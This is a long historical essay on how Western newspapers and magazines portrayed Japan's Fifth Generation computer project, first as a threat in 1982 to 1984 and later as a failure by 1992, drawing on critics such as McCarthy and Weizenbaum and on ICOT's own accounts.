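# Western press coverage of Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, 1982 to 1992

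## What Japan announced in 1981 and 1982

The Fifth Generation project, officially called Fifth Generation Computer Systems, was a Japanese government research effort to build computers that reason from stored knowledge. It began in 1982 with a ten-year plan and closed in March 1993, after an extra year for evaluation and improvements. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) paid for it, and a new institute in Tokyo, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), ran it. American and British newspapers and magazines first presented the project as a bid to dominate computing and, ten years later, as a failure. Both judgments depend on what Japan had set out to do, which the planners had publicly described in two rather different ways.

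### The planners, the conference and the institute

In the mid-1970s MITI asked the Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC) in Tokyo to look into a computer that would break with existing designs. Detailed planning ran from 1979 to 1981. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) relays an account by Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's researchers, of well over a hundred committee meetings. Tohru Moto-oka, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tokyo, chaired the main committee. The members JIPDEC listed came mostly from universities, government laboratories and electronics firms, though a shipbuilding company and a bank each had a seat.

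According to Furukawa, Japanese computers had by then matched the best foreign ones, and officials were debating whether national projects should stop trying to catch up with Western products and take on riskier research of their own. The American artificial intelligence researcher John McCarthy similarly described the project, in *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), as one Japanese attempt to get out of the habit of copying.

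MITI presented the plan at an international conference in Tokyo from 19 to 22 October 1981. The English proceedings, *Fifth Generation Computer Systems*, edited by Moto-oka, open with a keynote that was also the committee's preliminary report, followed by a paper on what society would need from such machines. According to Feigenbaum and McCorduck (1984), in *The fifth generation*, the government spoke of about $450 million in seed money over the decade and expected industry to match or double it. Ahl (1984), in *Progress on the project*, put the first year's allocation at only 470 million yen, about $2 million, and found in April 1984 that the companies had contributed no cash, only the part-time services of about 100 people.

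Specialists abroad took notice quickly. Within about a year, David Warren, an expert on the programming language the project had adopted, published a personal view, *A View Of The Fifth Generation and Its Impact* (Warren, 1982). It described the goal as "highly innovative computer systems for the 1990s" and discussed the reactions to the announcement as a separate topic.

ICOT opened on 14 April 1982. Its director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, was in his mid-forties and had resigned from the government's Electrotechnical Laboratory to take the post. He insisted that everyone else be under 35. About 40 researchers came on three-year loans from eight companies (Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC, Mitsubishi, Matsushita, Oki, Sharp and Toshiba) and two national laboratories. When Feigenbaum and McCorduck visited in August 1982, they found the researchers at long tables in a single room, with a couple of Apple IIs, a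 few minicomputers and four terminals connected to a distant mainframe. Some of the firms thought the project too ambitious and had sent people only under pressure from MITI.

Accounts differ on how far Fuchi could choose his staff. Feigenbaum and McCorduck wrote that he had picked most of them himself. Ten years later, as the project neared its end, Warren understood that ICOT could not hand-pick the majority, and counted this among its handicaps in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*. Nobody disputes that the staff numbered forty, which McCarthy pointed out was a tiny part of Japan's total computer effort.

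### Why "fifth"

People in the trade sorted computers into generations by their parts. First-generation machines used vacuum tubes, second-generation machines used transistors, and third-generation machines used integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip. The fourth generation was less clearly defined. JIPDEC's Yuji Yamadori, whose account Kahaner also reproduced, assigned it to computers with very densely packed chips. McCarthy called the term "an artefact of the trade press", which had first applied it to an IBM model not much different from its predecessor. Gaines's *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing* cites a 1974 forecast by an analyst named Withington, who expected a fifth generation with magnetic-bubble and holographic memories from 1982 onwards. The label was still unclaimed when Japan adopted it, at about the time Withington had forecast.

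Transistor computers had replaced vacuum-tube computers, and computers with integrated circuits had then replaced those. To people who knew this history, the name "Fifth Generation" could suggest that Japan's new machines would replace the computers then on sale, many of them American.

The planners intended to break with the standard computer design, named after the mathematician John von Neumann, in which a machine carries out instructions one after another. The committee wanted machines that split a task among many processors working at the same time (parallel processing) and drew conclusions from stored knowledge. Earlier generations of computers had differed in their components, whereas the fifth was to differ in how it worked and what people would use it for. A firm that only wanted to run its payroll had no obvious reason to replace its existing computer.

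### Logic programming and inference machines

To get from stored knowledge to conclusions, the planners chose logic programming. In an ordinary program the programmer spells out the steps. In a logic program the programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them. The best-known language for this is Prolog, which Alain Colmerauer and his colleagues created in Marseille in 1972. A complete logic program can be three lines long:

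- Hana is a parent of Ken.
- Ken is a parent of Yumi.
- x is a grandparent of z **if** x is a parent of y **and** y is a parent of z.

The first two lines are facts and the third is a rule, in which x, y and z stand for any person. Suppose a user asks who is a grandparent of Yumi. Prolog then proceeds as follows:

1. The question fits the conclusion of the rule, with Yumi in the place of z. Prolog replaces the question with the rule's two conditions: find an x who is a parent of some y, where that y is a parent of Yumi.
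2. It takes the first condition and looks for a fact that fits. "Hana is a parent of Ken" does, so x becomes Hana and y becomes Ken.
3. The second condition now reads "Ken is a parent of Yumi". That is the second fact. Nothing is left to prove, and the answer is Hana.

Each of these three matches is one logical inference. Thornburg (1983), in *The Fifth Generation*, explained the unit to readers of a home-computer magazine as one IF/THEN statement. Kowalski (1982), in *Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation*, described a fact as a rule without conditions, so facts count too. A machine's speed at this kind of work is therefore the number of logical inferences it makes per second, or LIPS. An inference machine is a computer designed to make inferences quickly.

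The example also shows why the planners paired logic with parallel hardware. If the two facts are in the opposite order, Prolog first tries Ken as x and Yumi as y. It then looks for a fact that makes Yumi her own parent, finds none, and goes back. This takes almost no time with two facts, but with a hundred thousand facts and rules there are many more dead ends. A machine with many processors could follow the alternatives at the same time. Kowalski, a London logician who had helped to found the field, thought this was the easiest kind of parallelism to build. He expected it to be harder to work on the two conditions of a rule at once when they share an unknown, as they do here, because two processors working separately might choose different people for y.

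Even Kowalski was surprised at how heavily Japan had committed to logic programming. He attributed the commitment to Fuchi, who had argued at the Tokyo conference that logic programming brought together trends in databases, software engineering, computer architecture and artificial intelligence. The project was meant to demonstrate Japanese originality, but it centered on a European invention. McCarthy reported that some Japanese university scientists complained of this kind of dependence on the West.

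### Stages and targets

The committee divided the work into three stages:

- three years on basic technologies;
- four years on small and medium-sized subsystems;
- three years on a complete prototype.

The prototype was to have about a thousand processors and run at between 100 million and 1 billion LIPS. According to Gaines, ICOT first wanted a single-processor inference machine running at 30,000 LIPS by December 1983, as a tool for its own researchers, and then a first parallel machine in late 1984.

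In his 1992 evaluation, Warren recalled that Prolog ran at 40,000 LIPS at best when Japan announced the project. Thornburg put the big computers of 1983 at up to 100,000 LIPS and an Apple II at about 100. By Warren's figure, the project's target of 100 million to 1 billion LIPS was 2,500 to 25,000 times the best Prolog speed of 1981. Most of the gain would have to come from using many processors at once. Spread evenly over a thousand processors, the target was 100,000 to 1 million LIPS each, or 2.5 to 25 times the 1981 best, which was ambitious but plausible. Getting a thousand processors to work efficiently on one problem was harder, and there was barely any experience with that. A forerunner that Moto-oka had built with a colleague ran on 24 cheap microprocessors, eight of which only passed messages.

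McCarthy was not enthusiastic about the project, but he considered parallel machines for logic programming "a straightforward engineering task" and had little doubt that this part would succeed. Anyone could check the result at the end by counting the processors and timing a program.

In 1981, Moto-oka told the conference that in the new systems "intelligence will be greatly improved to match that of a human being". Feigenbaum and McCorduck summed up the goal as computers that could converse in ordinary language, understand speech and pictures, learn, and make decisions. Warren later called the plan, as first described, "rather broad and fuzzy".

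*Supercomputers* (1983), a memorandum on the Japanese plans from the American Intelligence Community Staff, reproduced ten-year targets for some of these aims that the trade paper *Computerworld* had printed in November 1982. One was a translation system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90 percent accuracy. It would leave the remaining tenth to people and cost no more than 30 percent as much as human translation. Another was a family of expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to a narrow problem, for consultation on tasks such as medical diagnosis. Each would have at least 10,000 rules, and users would question it in ordinary speech.

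These figures are less firm than the processor count. It is unclear what the 90 percent target for translation measured, and a translation with nine words in ten right can still reverse the meaning of a contract. The same memorandum had a target for retrieving "1 unit of knowledge" within several seconds, but nobody had said what a unit of knowledge was. Nobody knew how to build such systems either, though engineers could at least see a route to a faster inference machine. McCarthy wrote that goals such as common-sense reasoning needed fundamental discoveries, which no one can schedule. On a visit to ICOT, he asked who was working on common sense and learned that nobody was.

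The formal goals in Furukawa's account are much narrower: a set of hardware and software technologies, and the prototype with its thousand processors. Fuchi also described the project this way. He told Ahl in 1984 that its purpose was basic technology, and that the better-managed fishing fleets and energy supplies Western readers had heard about would take much longer than ten years. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, the German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel (1992) wrote that the public had mistaken a vision of knowledge engineering (the building of expert systems) for the project's final targets. This understates the organisers' responsibility. The chairman of the planning committee spoke of human-level intelligence at the conference that announced the project, so reporters had reason to take it for the plan.

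A second Japanese project made things harder still for reporters. In January 1982, six companies and the Electrotechnical Laboratory began work, also with MITI money, on a very fast computer for numerical calculation, of the kind bought by weapons laboratories and weather forecasters. Its target was 10 billion arithmetic operations a second. Unlike the Fifth Generation project, it competed directly with American supercomputers. Gaines complained that much of the press lumped the two together, but the planners were partly responsible, since their committee had considered supercomputers for scientific calculation before settling on inference.

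### Japan's record

Readers would probably have taken a plan like this for science fiction if it had come from most other countries. Japan had recently overtaken the United States in car production, and its electronics firms were doing well in semiconductors, especially memory chips. Many Westerners gave MITI much of the credit. Gaines wrote that Japan's record in cars and semiconductors made its high-technology plans credible. In McCarthy's view, Japan had already replaced the Soviet Union as the world's second industrial power. He also thought the timing mattered, because Western productivity had stagnated, journalists had tired of the energy crisis, and the industrial countries were "ready for another bout of viewing with alarm".

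Japanese firms had succeeded in cars and memory chips by making known products better and more cheaply, but MITI deliberately designed the Fifth Generation project to do something else. The firms' record was therefore weaker evidence than it looked that Japan would succeed at open-ended research, especially with forty young engineers on loan. But it gave Western readers a reason to take even the grandest of the announced aims at face value.

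## Coverage of the project as a threat, 1982 to 1984

### From the trade press to the newspapers

Computer professionals read about the project before the general public did. In May 1982 Tom Manuel described the planned machine in the American magazine Byte, with separate parts for communicating with the user, solving problems and managing stored knowledge. On 17 November Rex Malik gave the ten-year targets for translation and expert systems in "Behind The Fifth Generation: A Personal View", published in a supplement to Computerworld. Officials in Washington relied partly on the trade press, and the Intelligence Community Staff attached material from both articles to its memorandum of January 1983.

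Newspapers took up the story that winter, and their headlines grew more combative. Miller (1985) listed many of the articles in *Fifth Generation Supercomputers*, an American study of the competition with Japan. On 2 November 1982 the Japan Economic Journal, an English-language weekly from Tokyo, still ran "IBM hopes to join Japan in Computer Development". The Financial Times followed on 16 December with "Super Breed Seen as Key to Leadership". In April 1983 the National Journal, a Washington policy weekly, ran "The Latest Target of the Japanese", and the Washington Post introduced "Japan's Super Computer Boss", who was heading efforts to "Leapfrog U.S. Technology". In June, six months before ICOT's first machine was due, Science News presented the United States as the challenger in *U.S. Challenges Japan in Planned ‘New-Generation’ Computers* (1983).

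An article by Edward Edelson, science editor of the New York Daily News, is better evidence of what readers learned in April 1983 than headlines, which editors usually write to attract attention. The blogger rbielak has put the text online in *Blast from the past*. Edelson reported a Japanese effort to make "supercomputers that can see, listen, talk and think", which American visitors had heard about at the 1981 conference. In the article, Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, a leading builder of expert systems, considered Japan the most urgent challenge yet to American dominance in computing. Jacob Schwartz of New York University thought the Japanese goals were unrealistic and expected machines that could dwarf human intelligence to take "the next couple of centuries".

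Edelson also reported that specialists estimated it took an hour to get one usable rule from a human expert, and that the United States had perhaps 50 to 100 people trained to do this. At that rate, the 10,000 rules that Japan planned for each consultation system would take one person about five years, before any corrections. Edelson wrote that the Japanese did not aim to have computers take over this work, although the targets listed in Computerworld had included doing it semi-automatically.

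Schwartz, the sceptic, agreed with Feigenbaum that American research was fragmented and that the best machines of the future would probably be Japanese unless Americans got organized. Readers who sided with either man therefore got the same advice, which was to organize American research.

Newsweek ran a cover story on the project on 4 July 1983. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, quoted a passage from it that autumn in The New York Review of Books. Newsweek promised "an astonishing new breed of weapons and military hardware", including drone aircraft, unmanned submarines and computers that would advise commanders in battle. It also quoted the head of the computing office at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funded long-range research for the Pentagon, as calling the field "a very sexy area to the military". The planners in Tokyo, by contrast, had talked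 about translation, medical diagnosis and an ageing population.

### Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book

Reporters were already using Feigenbaum as a source when *The Fifth Generation*, his book with the science writer Pamela McCorduck, came out in 1983. The book supplied much of the language others used to discuss the project. Feigenbaum and McCorduck opened with Sun Tzu, the ancient Chinese writer on war, and wrote that "the vital battlefield has become the international marketplace". They described Japan as being in a "race to become a postindustrial society".

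*The Fifth Generation* supported its military language with an economic argument. It said that wealth had once depended on land and then on capital, but would in future depend on knowledge, and that Japan, which had few natural resources, had understood this first. Machines that multiplied the output of engineers, managers and other professionals would improve everything else Japan sold, so even partial success would give Japan a long lead in the world's information business. To explain why Japan might overtake the inventors of artificial intelligence, the book compared the technology with the motor car in 1890, when a few hand-built vehicles existed and nobody had yet mass-produced them. Japan would do for artificial intelligence what Henry Ford later did for the car.

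The comparison with Ford assumed that reasoning machines had already been invented and only needed to be mass-produced. Ford could take apart a working car, but the authors acknowledged that existing programs reasoned only "in some limited sense". Japan's skill at mass production could not supply the missing invention.

They also wrote that "Japan's survival as a nation is at stake", meaning that a crowded country without oil had to become more productive. Thornburg wrote instead about a danger to the United States. In his July 1983 column for Compute!, he reported that Feigenbaum and McCorduck wanted Americans to pay attention "if we are to survive as a technological nation". He called the book "a call to arms" as praise, to distinguish it from scare books that argued for trade barriers.

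Other reviewers repeated the vocabulary with little criticism. The Christian Science Monitor's *The great race*, a review of 12 August 1983, said that whichever country introduced the new machines stood to gain "world economic and strategic preeminence". The reviewer reported the authors' estimate that the United States was two to three years ahead, and their complaint that it was "squandering our lead at the rate of one day per day". The review ended by recommending the book to anyone interested in "this crucial race".

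Two days later Steven Schlossstein reviewed Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book for the Dallas Morning News. He started in 1868 with the slogan of Meiji Japan, "Rich Country, Strong Army", went through its victories over China and Russia and the seizure of Manchuria, and presented MITI as the wartime Ministry of Munitions under a new name. He then moved on to cars, steel and television sets, and finally to artificial intelligence, in which he thought Japan already led, though Feigenbaum and McCorduck had said the opposite. Schlossstein ran a consulting firm on the Far East and had a novel about Japan's drive for high-tech supremacy due out that October.

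The British edition carried an endorsement from Sir Clive Sinclair, the home-computer manufacturer, who ranked the contest above every other battleground of the century and warned that the losers would be "out of the game". Birss repeated this in *Computers that think in Japanese?*, a review for the Press of Christchurch in May 1984. He applied the warning to New Zealand, and wanted more official help for artificial intelligence researchers there. He also warned readers that the book was "a polemic".

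*The Fifth Generation* considered whether the United States should muddle through, form industrial consortia, join forces with Japan, concentrate on software, or set up a national laboratory for knowledge technology, and it strongly favored the laboratory. Feigenbaum, its co-author, led one of the main groups in the field that the laboratory would fund, and according to Weizenbaum he had also co-founded two companies that sold artificial intelligence software. These interests do not make the argument wrong, and few people knew both the American work and ICOT as well as he did. But reviewers in Boston, Dallas and Christchurch introduced him as an eminent scientist without mentioning these interests, which would have helped their readers judge the argument.

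### Two Japanese projects in one story

Japan had separate national projects for reasoning machines and very fast calculators, and Edelson's thinking supercomputers belonged to neither. Thornburg nevertheless called the planned reasoning machine "a new type of super computer", and Sinclair described the quest for "fifth-generation supercomputers" as a battleground. The November 1983 trade-journal article *Intelligent supercomputers*, subtitled "the Japanese computer sputnik", treated the supercomputers of the 1990s as machines for artificial intelligence.

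Officials also confused the Fifth Generation project with Japan's supercomputer project. The charts circulated with the Intelligence Community Staff memorandum listed the two separately, but the covering letter asked whether the government should help to develop "the fifth generation supercomputer". The letter also rightly asked agencies whether they needed anything different from an artificial intelligence machine than from a "big number cruncher".

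Writers had access to published sources that distinguished the Fifth Generation project from Japan's supercomputer project. *Japanese supercomputer technology*, by B. L. Buzbee, R. H. Ewald and W. J. Worlton, appeared in Science in December 1982 and distinguished the two by purpose. It warned that if both succeeded, American military research might come to depend on foreign supercomputers, although only the supercomputer project could create that danger. In September 1983 Communications of the ACM, a leading computer science journal, carried *Introduction to the fifth generation*, which placed the project alongside national projects in supercomputing and robotics. Creative Computing (1984) gave separate budgets, about $300 million for supercomputers and $450 million for the Fifth Generation.

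The confusion mattered because the supercomputer contest was real and close. BusinessWeek's *The Battle of the Supercomputers* (1983) covered Hitachi and Fujitsu, which planned to deliver machines faster than the American ones by 1984 and to lead the industry by 1990. According to Miller, 38 of the 50 American-made supercomputers at work in 1982 were in the United States, 25 of them in government laboratories, and many of their uses were secret. A reader who confused the two projects could believe that the forty young engineers at ICOT would threaten weapons laboratories within a year or two, or that Fujitsu was about to sell a machine that could think.

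The supercomputer market was also tiny. Miller put it at about 1 percent of the computer business, with perhaps 60 sales expected in 1985, so an order won by Hitachi was quite possibly one lost by Cray Research, the leading American maker. The idea of a contest with one winner therefore fit supercomputers much better than it fit computing as a whole.

When Ahl visited ICOT for Creative Computing in April 1984, he remarked that many journalists mentioned the Fifth Generation project and supercomputers "in the same breath". Fuchi told him that the project's real effect would be on personal computers. Fuchi also admitted to "a very skeptical opinion of AI for a long time", though he had never thought it impossible. When asked about the project's wider purpose, he said he wanted America and other countries to cooperate in creating the new computers instead of competing for short-term gains.

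The magazine printed the interview in August 1984, ten pages after the start of a long extract from Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book. The extract presented the project as an offensive, with references to Sun Tzu and the battlefield, but in the interview the project's director sounded like a man running a laboratory. He also gave modest budget figures. Government funding had risen to 5.1 billion yen for 1984, a little over $22 million, which was about half the yearly average implied by the announced $450 million over ten years.

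### The critics' arguments

McCarthy, like Feigenbaum, was a Stanford professor and a senior figure in artificial intelligence. His *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* ran in April 1984 in *Reason*, a libertarian monthly. He expected Japan to build its parallel machines on schedule, but not to give them common sense by then. He disputed that the United States needed a national plan in response.

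McCarthy based his argument on the difference between engineering and discovery. The Apollo moon programme had a fairly precise plan from the start for getting all the way to its goal, so its managers could push what was in the plan and ruthlessly cut everything else. In artificial intelligence, nobody could predict which research would matter, and managers who cut in the same way might cut an idea they needed. A single government plan would also tend to go to the group with the best political skills. He pointed out that integrated circuits had grown out of an approach the government had declined to support in 1960. He wanted researchers to propose their own goals and funders to choose among them.

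McCarthy credited Feigenbaum and McCorduck with proper caution about the kind of project America needed. Weizenbaum and Birss both understood the book to call for an effort on the scale of the space programme. Readers evidently did not all take the same proposal from the book, although an effort can be as large as Apollo without being managed like it. McCarthy had a stake in the matter, since he specialised in common-sense reasoning and money for unsolicited proposals would have suited that work, but his example of the integrated circuit is still fair.

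He also wrote about the coverage itself. Publicity for artificial intelligence, he wrote, seemed to come round every seven years, when every editor wanted a story, freelancers supplied them, and the editors then tired of the subject. This time the stories had more facts behind them because companies had begun to pay for expert systems. Western computer scientists had also used the Japanese announcement to spur on their colleagues and governments, in language that suggested "only one computer industry can survive". He was blunter in the notes he kept with *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck*, where he wrote "It isn't a struggle to the death" and said that journalists had a convention of threatening readers with death to hold their attention.

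Weizenbaum's attack, in The New York Review of Books of 27 October 1983, was broader. He agreed with McCarthy that the hardware would probably be good, though he expected nothing radically ahead of American designs. On the software, he noted that Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence, had written in 1958 that machines able to think, learn and create already existed. Readers could not tell from words such as "judgment" and "understanding" what the Japanese machines would do. By Simon and Newell's standard, Japan was promising hardly anything new, but if the words kept their ordinary meanings, he considered the prospects of full success "very dim".

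Weizenbaum objected mainly to the world the book recommended. The book described a robot that would listen to old people's stories without tiring, a mechanical doctor to whom patients could speak frankly, and a newspaper that learned its reader's tastes and grievances. Weizenbaum saw a society in which people would hardly need to meet, and thought that a system that knew what angered someone could just as easily inform the police. He asked what was wrong with doctors if patients preferred a terminal. He also rejected the terms of the race, asking whether there were really no alternatives "other than that 'we' win or lose".

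Weizenbaum then asked what an American project would be for. Feigenbaum and McCorduck quoted a Pentagon official who would pay for one if somebody found a good defence use, and they insisted that there were other compelling reasons. Weizenbaum found only military reasons in the remaining forty pages of text, and he thought students should know that before choosing a laboratory. He also criticised their scholarship. They claimed that John von Neumann had left a long published argument that computers would never be intelligent, but Weizenbaum knew of no such work.

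The review opened less fairly. Weizenbaum took a passage in which Feigenbaum and McCorduck warned intellectuals not to ignore the computer, removed the word for the computer, and suggested that Goebbels could have spoken the result. The three continued the quarrel in letters that the magazine printed on 8 December. Feigenbaum and McCorduck answered the Goebbels comparison well by proposing to put "reading and writing" into the same gap, since the written word had also supported plenty of wickedness. They said the robot for the elderly was an obvious joke and teased their "old pal" for repeating himself, but they did not produce the von Neumann reference or a civilian reason for the project. Weizenbaum replied that he and Feigenbaum had been friends for over twenty years and had never quarrelled before the book. The joke did not reassure him, because he believed that somebody could and would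 build the robot.

Malcolm Peltu, a British writer on technology, stated his objection in the title of a 1983 piece in the journal Behaviour and Information Technology, "The dangers of Fifth-Generation Ballyhoo". Newsweek had carried the alarm on its cover, but the longest objections to it appeared in highbrow periodicals with small circulations, the kind that Feigenbaum and McCorduck had mocked intellectuals for relying on.

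### The Western programmes

By 1984 three large Western research programmes were under way, and people commonly described them as answers to Japan. The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), based in Austin, Texas, was a consortium of American companies led by Admiral Bobby Inman, a former head of the National Security Agency. The British government ran the Alvey programme. In the United States, DARPA ran Strategic Computing to develop machine intelligence for military use.

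*Less than Meets the Eye*, an editorial in the computing magazine Abacus, described MCC as a reaction to the Fifth Generation. The popular alarm came too late to have started either MCC or Britain's Alvey programme. Companies founded MCC in 1982, before the book and Newsweek's cover appeared. British officials had attended the Tokyo conference in October 1981, and the committee that proposed the Alvey programme reported in 1982. McCarthy, who distrusted government plans, welcomed MCC because industry was paying for it.

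The American government moved more slowly. On 24 January 1983 a committee convened by the White House science office discussed supercomputers and the Japanese plans without reaching a consensus. Two days later an official wrote in the Intelligence Community Staff memorandum that there was no strong commitment to "any concentrated reaction to the potential Japanese computer project". The meeting came fifteen months after the Tokyo conference, which Richard Dolen of the Office of Naval Research had attended. Washington had not depended on reporters for its information. The charts drew on articles from Byte and Computerworld, but also on a briefing and a memorandum from May 1981, five months before the conference.

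Strategic Computing followed later in 1983, so the book and the newspapers could have influenced this programme. KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat*, an anonymous online history, reports the American National Research Council's judgment that the Fifth Generation project was among the Japanese announcements that helped to stimulate it. The same history says the project alone did not cause any of the three, and points to military needs, worries about semiconductors and lobbying by academics. The Pentagon official in Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book fits this account, since he wanted a defence application before he would fund anything.

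The announcement in Tokyo therefore did more to start the Western programmes than the press did. The coverage gave researchers and officials a public reason for money they already wanted, which probably mattered more in Washington than in London. Gaines wrote in 1984 that, after the first shock, Western research had quickly reoriented to match the Japanese plan. Miller suggested in 1985 that Japan might have done everyone "a great service".

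## From first doubts to the lost generation story, 1984 to 1992

### The cuts of 1984

In August 1984, about a year after Newsweek's cover story, the New York Times published a report by Andrew Pollack headlined "Japan Appears to Falter Attempting to Create New Computer". Ken Laws (1984), in *Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, summarised it on 15 August for an artificial intelligence discussion group on Usenet, a forerunner of internet forums. Fuchi had told Pollack that budget cuts had drastically reduced the work on vision, speech understanding and translation. These abilities had impressed newspaper readers most. ICOT had kept its core programme on reasoning, written language and software that helps people write programs. It had also finished its first stage on schedule, producing a database machine and a machine that made inferences one at a time.

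Pollack reported that the government had cut funding for the second stage by half. The cut was almost certainly from what the planners had requested, because actual spending was rising. According to figures Kahaner relayed, the first three years cost about 8 billion yen and the next four about 22 billion, so average annual spending doubled. Fuchi did not seem upset, and said he had personally found it "rather difficult to spend 100 billion yen", a sum close to the $450 million announced at the start. Other officials said that the original proposals had been too generous, that vague goals naturally became narrower, and that private companies were already working on the problems ICOT had dropped.

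The headline therefore fit the project's ambitions better than its progress. But Pollack also described a real risk. With less money, ICOT could explore fewer approaches to the parallel machine, and dead ends in the second stage would endanger the third.

ICOT also had trouble finding researchers. It wanted to grow from 50 to 100 in the following year, but Japan had few specialists in artificial intelligence, and the companies did not want to lend more staff. The companies were also reluctant to pay for speculative research, and Fuchi worried that their money would limit his freedom. An official at Fujitsu, Japan's largest computer company, told Pollack that the project would produce technology for the 1990s, "But we need products for our customers before the 1990s." Eight years later, Pollack counted the industry's lack of interest among the project's failures.

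### ICOT's message to reporters

ICOT held its second international conference in Tokyo in November 1984 and printed a separate selection of the papers for journalists, *FGCS'84 Proceedings for Press* (1984). It contains six papers, all by people at the institute. The first is Fuchi's "Revisiting Original Philosophy of Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project". The others deal with the project's status and plans, hardware, basic software, and new sequential inference machine. None of the titles mentions vision, speech or translation.

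Journalists who attended could also hear two talks on broader themes, according to ICOT's *FGCS'84 Conference Report* (1984). A senior MITI official gave the keynote "Towards an Advanced Information Society", and the American sociologist Ezra Vogel, who had written the bestseller *Japan as Number One*, lectured on information societies. The ministry was still linking the project to the future of society, while the institute was distributing papers on inference machines. The trade magazine Electronics Week ran an article, listed by Miller, with the headline "Cautiously Optimistic Tone Set for 5th Generation".

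Four computer scientists from the University of Waterloo visited laboratories at Mitsubishi, Oki and Fujitsu, then attended the conference, and reported to the Canadian government in December. In their report, *Fifth Generation Computing 1984* (Aleliunas, Burkowski and colleagues, 1984), they agreed with Pollack that ICOT had met the first stage's objectives on time. They found no single result "technologically breathtaking" and thought some of the work naive. They added that Japan had taken few breathtaking steps in cars or consumer electronics either.

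Visitors to Fujitsu noticed "less than overwhelming enthusiasm" for the project. Oki and Mitsubishi each assured the visitors that their own company sent ICOT its best young engineers and that the other companies sent third-raters.

The Waterloo group's most serious doubt was about parallel processing. One of the few papers at the conference with experimental results had measured how much of a logic program's work several processors could do at once. The researchers could keep at most four to six processors busy, and the programs ran only two to four times as fast as on one. ICOT was planning a machine with about a thousand processors, nearly all of which would be idle if most programs behaved like this. Aleliunas and colleagues called the data very preliminary and suspected that careless programming might explain the result. They also doubted that the project's wider goals required a giant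 machine, since desktop computers were already replacing mainframes.

Pollack had reported that ICOT had dropped goals it did not need in order to build its inference machines. The experiment raised doubts about the part of the project ICOT had kept, and little would remain without it.

Even so, the Canadians wanted their government to respond to Japan by immediately starting a joint programme between universities and industry. They also said that researchers in other countries were defending their own proposals by comparing them with the Japanese one.

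### Milder stories, 1986 to 1989

Some coverage remained optimistic after 1984. In September 1986, The Christian Science Monitor's *A byte closer to 'thinking' computer* included an interview with Fuchi, who by then had about 80 researchers and expected the first parallel inference machine in the spring of 1988. "We may fail," he said, smiling, but the reporter thought he was "probably being too modest".

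Fuchi again preferred cooperation to a race, and said he wanted to share the results with everyone. The reporter mentioned Western alarm only to ask him about it, and contrasted ICOT's peaceful aims with the Pentagon's interest in pilotless vehicles that could ambush tanks. One of those aims was a voice-operated translation machine, though Pollack had reported two years earlier that the project had cut back its work on both speech and translation.

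Speech came up again when MITI approved the last stage, for 1989 to 1992. The trade news service Tech Monitor reported that the ministry would spend about $240 million on a prototype with 1,000 processors. It said the machine would be 500 times as fast as the best mainframes of the day and able to interpret human speech. MITI may have brought speech back, or a reporter may have copied it from an old description, but either way the report gave readers another reason to expect a machine that could understand speech.

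In October 1989 ICOT showed one of its parallel machines to American scientists and reporters at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. The Los Angeles Times article *'Fifth-Generation Computer' Makes U.S. Debut* reported that the "fifth-generation machine--about the size of two refrigerators--doesn't talk". It said Japan had announced a computer that would "think, talk and respond to voice commands", but that the project had gone in a very different direction.

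Ewing Lusk, one of the host scientists at Argonne, thought the project was "pretty much on track" and that the machine combined parallel hardware with logic programming better than American machines did. His colleague Ross Overbeek credited the Japanese with pioneering some aspects of the technology. Fuchi said that the main goal was now parallel processing and the programming that went with it, and that progress had been very satisfactory.

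Chris Mead, who edited a newsletter called Japan High Tech Review in Phoenix, thought markets were generally quicker than governments at finding out what works. He also pointed out that Japan had promised 1,000 processors, but its largest machine so far had 64. "That's quite a step down from 1,000 to 64," he said. The machine on show had 16, and the Japanese said the larger one was too heavy to bring.

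Mead's comparison was premature, because the plan reserved the thousand processors for the final prototype, and the final stage had just begun. Lusk reminded the reporters that they were seeing one stage of the work. Mead's more general point about governments was harder to answer with a demonstration, and it outlasted the comparison.

The article also exaggerated the project's size by calling it a "multibillion-dollar effort". The total would have been about $1.35 billion even if industry had contributed as much as the government hoped. The inflated figure made a machine the size of two refrigerators seem a much poorer return than it was on the few hundred million dollars the government actually provided.

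### "Japan's Lost Generation"

ICOT held its final conference in Tokyo from 1 to 5 June 1992, and almost 2,000 people attended. On the last day the New York Times published another story by Pollack, "'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation". Thayer Watkins later reproduced the story, possibly abridged, on a San José State University website (Watkins, in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*).

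Pollack began by writing that a "bold 10-year effort by Japan to seize the lead in computer technology" was "fizzling to a close". He wrote that the project had missed many of its goals and had not produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. After spending $400 million, the government was willing to give the software away to anyone, "even foreigners". In this opening, Pollack judged the project as a failed attempt to beat the United States. Feigenbaum and McCorduck had described its aim that way, but Fuchi had not.

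In the text that Watkins reproduced, Pollack did not say which goals the project had missed, and it had several sets of them. A reader in 1992 could not tell whether he meant the processor count, the talking machines of 1981, or the speech and vision work that he himself had reported as cut in 1984. His figure of $400 million was reasonable. The Monitor had given the same amount as the project's budget in 1986, and *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) put the final total at $416.54 million.

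Pollack sharply contrasted the free software with the project's early days, when it "spread fear in the United States". But sharing the results had been an aim from the start. Ehud Shapiro, an Israeli computer scientist, wrote after a visit in 1982 that Japan planned to make the results available to the international community. Shapiro (1992) quoted that report at the June conference and called MITI's decision consistent with it. Tech Monitor had also reported, when the last stage began, that MITI would give foreign companies free access to the project's patents and copyrights. Americans did fear the project, but Pollack didn't mention that American writers and researchers had done much to spread that fear.

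#### Fuchi's reply

The story ran with a photograph of Fuchi, who was in charge of the project. The caption quoted him as saying, "Ten years ago we faced criticism of being too reckless". In what reads as a confession, he added that criticism now came from inside and outside Japan "because we have failed to achieve such grand goals".

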